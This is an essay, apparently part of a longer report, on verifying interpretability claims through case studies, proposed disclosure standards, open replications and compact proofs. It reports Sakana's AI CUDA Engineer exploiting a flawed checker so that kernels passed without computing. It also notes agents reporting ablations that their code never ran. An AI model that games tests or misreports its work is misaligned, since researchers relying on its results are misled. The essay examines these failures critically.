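The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, which fits Goodfire's account. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Tracing a single prediction in the largest model would mean considering 286,000 neurons.

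inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's method had left one group of neurons, the shared expert, untouched. Counting that group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the groups Goodfire measured. Ranking all the active neurons together, it needed 12% to stay within the 2.9% limit.

The post's title claims more than its results support. A model can use hundreds of thousands of neurons at once even if each is easy to describe, and the team did not look at what any neuron means. The team has announced a separate study that will test the 90% figure directly.

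Some support has come from Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in response to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the Gospel author John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire, because the two questions are on unrelated topics. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

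This is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron that never adds two unrelated concepts at once might still have different functions on different occasions. The practical results are also mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons work about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, but usually less well than trained classifiers for detecting harmful text.

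### Two promoted claims that outsiders tested

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had only 27 million parameters, yet the company reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which some much larger language models did worse. Its developers credited its brain-inspired design, in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out the details.

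ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that runs the benchmark, published an analysis about seven weeks later, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. Its team ran the released code and came close to the reported score on the public puzzles. On hidden puzzles, the model scored 32%, which is still impressive for its size. The team then replaced the two modules with a similarly sized ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of the original model's score, although the team had not tuned its settings.

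Most of the performance came from things the original paper had emphasised less, including an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for it to improve, and training on the example pairs supplied with the test puzzles. When ARC Prize trained the model on those pairs alone, the model still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% for the full method.

The score was real, but the explanation for it was mostly wrong. Reproducing the score would never have revealed this. ARC Prize found it by removing the component credited with the score, which then changed little.

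The other case involved an AI agent's own output. In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. This system uses language models to write and improve kernels, the small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and published thousands of them.

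Within about a day, users on X had found that some of the best results were false. One supposedly very fast kernel ran about three times slower than the ordinary code. The evaluation was flawed because the checking program calculated the right answer first and left it in memory, where a kernel could reuse it and pass the test without doing the calculation. Sakana confirmed that its system had exploited the flaw, apologised and promised to revise its claims.

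Sakana's system kept whichever kernels scored best, so once a few happened to exploit the flaw, it favoured them. The highest scores were therefore the most likely to be wrong, without anyone at Sakana having to fake anything. A team that publishes an agent's best results should expect the same problem.

### What early release gains and costs

Supporters of early release point out that it brings criticism sooner, and all three cases support this to some degree. The speed depended mainly on how definite the claim was. Outsiders needed about a day to find out whether a kernel ran faster, while ARC Prize needed about seven weeks to analyze HRM. Cammarata's essay drew expert opinions within four days, but inneratom-ai's measurements took 44 days and tested the follow-up's claim instead of the essay's. Critics can't quickly refute the claim that "most neurons are readable" until someone defines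 "readable".

Publishing early also establishes who had an idea first. Shone and Dunlap published similar conclusions five weeks after the essay, so Goodfire might have lost some credit by waiting. But the researchers who get the most attention are not always first. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025, almost a year before the essay, that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful to the model. Goodfire's follow-up lists other earlier work on neurons.

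The best argument for early release may be that it lets people discuss and build on ideas that are not ready for a journal. Cammarata withdrew a well-known interpretation of Cammarata's own earlier work, and the withdrawal is useful to other researchers even if the replacement is wrong. In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau built on HRM in *Less is More*, which dropped the hierarchy, kept the repeated refinement and reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with a network of 7 million parameters, about a quarter of HRM's size.

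However, the companies that announced the results had something to gain. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. There's no evidence that the talks influenced the essay's content. But a company in that position has a reason to promote its most surprising result, and surprising results are less likely to be true to begin with. In the earlier calculation, with a prior of 1%, only 14% of positive results were true, even after a single planned analysis.

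Press coverage dropped some of the caveats, mostly in headlines. Leiphone stated in its headline that 99% of neurons are clearly visible, but mentioned only in the article that the figure covers one layer of an image network. Landymore's headline described the essay as "explosive", but in the article Landymore reminds readers that everything depends on Cammarata being correct. IBTimes UK put Nanda's objection directly under its headline. The experts' disagreement was clear from the full articles, but someone who saw only the headlines might have missed it.

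Corrections can get little attention. During its first week on LessWrong, inneratom-ai's post had a score of 1 and no comments. testingthewaters's post had a score of 7 and no comments. Forum scores do not measure readership, and both accounts were little known, but the contrast with an essay that Altman publicly praised is clear. The correction to the AI CUDA Engineer announcement did spread. It came while people were still discussing the announcement, and "three times slower" was as easy to repeat as "100 times faster". A finding that the share of neurons falls while their number rises is much harder to repeat.

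The consequences of waiting would have differed greatly among the three teams. Sakana could have asked one outside programmer to time its fastest kernels, and would probably have found the flaw in a day. A long delay for HRM would have kept a useful model from the people who worked out why it succeeded. Goodfire's case is closer to Sakana's, because its technical paper came only 26 days after its essay. It could have published the two together, which would have given the first readers experiments to argue about as well as a hypothesis.

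## Proposed standards for publishing mechanistic claims

The rules of conferences and preprint servers make authors responsible for their papers but set no standard of evidence for mechanistic claims. Interpretability researchers have proposed several standards. The least demanding is that authors write down their assumptions.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that interpretability papers often confuse two questions: what changed when the researchers intervened, and why that change shows that a particular mechanism is responsible. A patching experiment answers the first question, but answering the second requires assumptions, such as that the patch did not open a pathway the model normally leaves unused. Economists call these identification assumptions, because they are the conditions under which the data single out a cause. Economists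 often disagree about whether a study's assumptions hold, but by convention they state them in the study.

Under Lin and Liu's rule, authors who make a causal claim would have to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
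4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of how much a violation would matter, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

Because the fourth item lets authors describe a result that would damage their claim without looking for one, the rule takes little more than a page of writing to follow, but it is also fairly weak.

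Stating assumptions explicitly could have helped with research on sparse autoencoders. Researchers who explain a model through the features an autoencoder finds usually assume that these features are the model's own basic units, rather than one of many ways to divide up its activity. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues, who trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one. If earlier researchers had written the assumption down, some might have tried a second size, and readers would have known which conclusions to revisit.

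Lin and Liu audited ten papers to show that papers leave such assumptions out. They deliberately chose papers that covered four kinds of research (circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing), several venues, and both early and recent work. One person coded all ten. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The coder found no test in any of the papers that could refute an assumption. Five papers treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three did so partly. The two that did not do this were both critiques of interpretability methods.

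Lin and Liu acknowledge that ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common the problem is. Some of their judgments are also debatable. They criticise Wang and colleagues' IOI paper for not engaging with a concern about parallel pathways, but by their own account another team raised that concern a year later, and the IOI paper did report the circuit's backup heads. Lin and Liu also say that Wang and colleagues patched ten heads, although the circuit has 26.

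In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. This adds almost no evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and nobody would put such a section in an abstract. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules could equally have been unclear. The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, because readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions.

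### Public review that continues after publication

Authors can disclose only the assumptions they have noticed. To help others notice the rest, Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and small corrections to any paper at any time, and comment on individual plots. Checking someone else's ablation currently earns little credit, so the platform would record each person's reviews and partial results, much as GitHub records programmers' contributions.

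In a LessWrong comment that most readers of the original paper will never see, a researcher retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, a strict method that swaps activity between inputs the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuit recovered a smaller fraction of the original logit difference than the published figure of 87% would suggest. The commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers, and someone may since have settled the question in another thread.

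Recurring points on the platform would develop into guidelines for auditors. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that flags possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions of their symptoms. A paper names the components responsible. Auditors inspect the prompts, confirm that the altered versions are realistic and reproduce the main plots on new examples. They then notice that the paper measured success by the probability of the label "urgent". When they switch to the logit difference, they find that several components that looked important have almost no effect or the opposite effect.

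The third part of the proposal is a record of what each claim depends on, down to the individual experiment or plot. If one piece of evidence failed, the system would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them. This would have helped when Cammarata withdrew the old reading of the cat-and-car neuron, because nobody has a list of the papers that relied on it. Lan and colleagues also suggest calculating how certain each claim is from the claims it depends on. They intend the results only as suggestions, but a figure like 0.83 would look much more exact than the human judgments behind it.

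They have built one small piece, an AI tool that checks a written explanation of a circuit for evidence on ten points. A sample explanation of IOI passed eight. It did not show that the circuit stayed the same when the random seed changed, or when the search broke ties differently in choosing which parts to remove. Tan found agents reporting ablations that their code did not contain, and the tool would count those as evidence because it reads only the text.

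The platform would need many active users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not recruited them. This may be the largest obstacle, as the lack of response to inneratom-ai's post on LessWrong suggests.

### What open replications have found

Another approach is to recruit people to do the checking. Second Look Research's *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* describes a summer 2026 fellowship for replicating AI safety papers. Under the group's founding document, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, replicators start from scratch and follow the paper's description. If the result does not appear, they contact the authors, and if the two sides still disagree, they publish the authors' comment with the replication. The document also says that a team sent to find bad papers will come back with a convincing story, just as a team sent to find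 haunted houses would.

The group chooses papers partly by how influential they are, how much other research depends on them and how likely they seem to fail, so the failure rate it finds will not be the whole field's. Its founder expects most replications to confirm the original paper and find at most two very minor issues.

One of the replications repeated an experiment that Lindsey had published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Lindsey told Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The pattern of internal activity associated with the word was stronger when the models were told to think about it. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same effect in 14 open models with between 270 million and 235 billion parameters. The replicators also improved the baseline by comparing the pattern's strength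 with that of patterns for other, unrelated words, whereas Lindsey had compared it with zero.

The effect is therefore more general than the original paper could show, but its cause is less clear. It did not clearly grow with model size, though the replicators tested too few models in each family to rule out a trend. It also appeared in models so small that they doubt it involves any awareness of internal states. They suspect the instruction simply marks the sentence as worth attending to, but this is still a guess because they didn't trace the attention heads involved.

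Others have tried to repeat a more striking experiment of Lindsey's, in which researchers insert the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and ask whether it detects an injected thought. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. *Introspection or entropy?* found the effect in open models, but traced the shifts in their answers to how confident the models already were about answering yes or no. This is a serious rival explanation for the open models, but it may not apply to Claude. Outsiders cannot insert anything into Claude's activity, so, as one commenter pointed out, only someone at Anthropic could run the decisive test.

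According to Second Look Research, its replicators encountered incomplete code, settings that didn't match the paper, and papers with no public code. Once the group has a working version, rerunning an experiment on a new model costs between nothing and about $5,000. Through such reruns, it found that earlier results from Google on monitoring models' written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5. Writing a clear account of a result can take longer than the engineering.

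Some readers doubted that the project was needed. One asked for a recent example of an important paper whose early replication would have saved researchers effort. The founder offered only an older case, a Redwood Research paper whose authors had already admitted that parts of it were misleading. Another reader suspected AI companies already replicate the most important results internally. The founder doubted this and said the companies do not publish such checks, so outsiders cannot benefit from them.

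Anthropic has also published outsiders' comments on its interpretability papers. The most useful comments contain new experiments, as Neel Nanda's comments on Bricken and colleagues' paper did. A more recent case is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a "J-space", a set of internal representations that a model can report on. The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes information available for conscious thought.

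*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the work, not a replication, by two neuroscientists known for global workspace theory. They exchanged several rounds of questions with the team, which revised the report partly in response. This gave them more influence on the paper than most peer reviewers have, but it also made them less independent of the result.

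The J-lens, which the paper uses to read the J-space, is supposed to improve on the older logit lens, especially in early layers. An outside test, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and slightly better at only one of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. These are old, small models, so the result doesn't refute findings about Claude, but it does suggest that the J-lens isn't better in every model. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* demonstrates the J-space in the open model Qwen, but it uses chosen examples, so it isn't a test. The neuroscientists' commentary is on Anthropic's site and the GPT-2 test is on LessWrong, so a reader could easily find one and miss the other.

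### Claims that carry their own check

In mathematics, authors can publish a proof in a form that a computer can check. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. In autumn 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and it passed Lean's check. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (Gil Kalai, 2026) discusses the disproof. The conjecture held that on any polyhedron, a flat-sided shape that can have any number of dimensions, the shortest route along the edges between two corners is never longer than some fixed polynomial in the number of sides. Readers can accept the disproof without trusting OpenAI or its model, because Lean applies the same check whoever wrote the proof.

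People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. The original Hirsch conjecture set the limit at n − d steps for a polyhedron with n sides in d dimensions, and mathematicians had refuted it by 2010. The new result must show that for every polynomial limit, some polyhedron exceeds it. If the formal statement had been only that some polyhedron exceeds n − d, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of something mathematicians already knew.

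"This head carries the name to the output" isn't a statement that Lean could check, because nobody has defined "carries" precisely enough. The nearest thing in interpretability is a compact proof, the method behind the guaranteed accuracies that Wu and colleagues calculated in the dispute over group operations. A program called a verifier computes the guarantee from the explanation and the network's weights:

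V(θ, E) ≤ accuracy of the network with weights θ

E is the explanation and V is the verifier's result. If the verifier is sound, a bad explanation can produce a low guarantee but never a false one, so the guarantee holds even if a careless agent wrote the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging causal explanations however researchers arrived at them.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) developed the idea on small networks that pick the largest of several numbers. Even for this task, trying every input soon takes a lot of computation, since four numbers between 1 and 64 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers wrote proofs that used different amounts of understanding of the network. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes shorter proofs possible, and that a tighter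 guarantee indicates a more faithful explanation.

The networks had one layer of attention heads and no blocks of neurons. Even for networks this simple, the researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof that deals with what the heads write, and the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the networks. The main obstacle was that small errors accumulate. Suppose an explanation covers ten parts of a network, but the unexplained behaviour of each part could shift the score by up to 1.5 points either way. A proof has to allow for all ten errors pointing in the same direction, a shift of 15 points. If the right answer leads by 10 points, the proof can't guarantee that the network will choose it. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, their typical total would be only about 4.7 points (1.5 × √10), and the network would nearly always be right.

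The researchers suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. This might make the method practical for larger networks, but it would give up the certainty that makes a proof valuable. Wu and colleagues' later work also used tiny networks. Even a strong guarantee wouldn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. People or agents will therefore still need to repeat the experiments in AI-authored reports about language models for some time yet.

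### One report under these proposals

The imaginary report from earlier shows what the proposals would require. In it, an agent disabled one attention head in a small model, reported that success on Mary-and-John sentences fell from 99% to 60%, and concluded that the head carries the name to the output.

Under Lin and Liu's rule, the abstract would state that the claim is causal and rests on an ablation. Lan and colleagues' audit steps would require the exact model, code, sentences, random seeds and metrics, most of which belong to the bundle that MechEvalAgent receives anyway. Because an agent did the work, the author should also release its log and a list of every head, set of sentences and metric it tried, so that readers can see any selection. The section on assumptions might look like this:

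| Assumption | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the head's output removes its information and does no other damage | Use the head's average output instead of zero | A much smaller drop |
| No other head compensates for the loss | Disable likely backup heads at the same time | A much larger drop than the separate drops added together |
| The order of the names does not matter | Name John first in half the sentences | A drop in only one order |
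| The head carries the name itself, not its position | Patch the head into two corrupted prompts, one with the answer first and one with it second | The patch restores the behaviour in only one of them |

Anyone who filled in the third row honestly would probably notice that all the sentences name Mary first, but the table would not show that the 60% came from an outdated script.

An outsider should begin by rerunning the released script, because that takes the least work. The current version gives 85%, so the drop is 14 points instead of 39. Next, the outsider would write new code that uses the head's average output, and test 1,000 sentences in each order. If success is now 90% when Mary comes first and 98% when John does, the margin of error on the 90% is about two points, so the drop when Mary comes first is real, though much smaller than the agent reported. On a model this small, the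 work might take an afternoon.

Before anyone had done this, the report could fairly have claimed, "In an AI agent's tests, which nobody else has repeated, zeroing this head lowered success from 99% to 60% on sentences that name Mary first." It should not have claimed that the head carries the name, because the agent had shown only that disabling the head lowered success.

Afterwards, the claim should read: "Replacing this head's output with its average lowers success from 99% to 90% when the answer is the first name, and to 98% when it is the second. An independent team obtained these figures with its own code." If the patches then restored 75% of the behaviour in one corrupted prompt and 20% in the other, as in the earlier example, the author could add that the head seems to signal the answer's position more than the name. It would still be premature to call this a circuit, because nobody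 has tested whether this head and a few others are enough to produce the behaviour.

The correction also has to reach people who have already cited the 60% figure. A record of dependencies like the one Lan and colleagues propose would do this automatically, provided later authors had linked their claims to the original experiment.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry that checklists create false confidence. Lan and colleagues reply that their guidelines are meant to be one consideration among many, and that passing one audit doesn't make a study robust. Lin and Liu expect some authors to write boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish it from assumptions that come with real tests. That is harder when an agent writes the report, because it can list specific, sensible assumptions in seconds and describe tests it never ran. A completed checklist is therefore mainly useful for deciding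 what to rerun.

Small teams may struggle to do the extra work. Lan and colleagues answer that the requirements should be minimal, and that a team unable to run a test should report greater uncertainty rather than be excluded. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* argues for moving this work to a central group, since computing alone can cost thousands of dollars even for a minimal version of some replications. Its author considers it unreasonable to expect a researcher with 50 papers to answer every critique of each one.

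Automation could reduce the cost of checking, though not yet by enough. In a social-science study, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that AI working alone had a reproduction rate of 37%. They considered AI-only checks valuable where nobody could afford human review, but saw no immediate advantage in adding general-purpose language models to human-supervised checks.

The remaining objection is that the field is too young for fixed rules. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should change as the field learns, and that general methods such as activation patching are likely to outlast particular techniques. Lin and Liu point out that their rule does not impose any one theory of causation. The objection is still partly valid for rules about method. A rulebook from 2022 might well have included an instruction to corrupt prompts with random noise, a year before Zhang and Nanda showed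 how misleading that can be. A rule that authors must report how they corrupted their prompts would have needed no revision and helped others find the problem.
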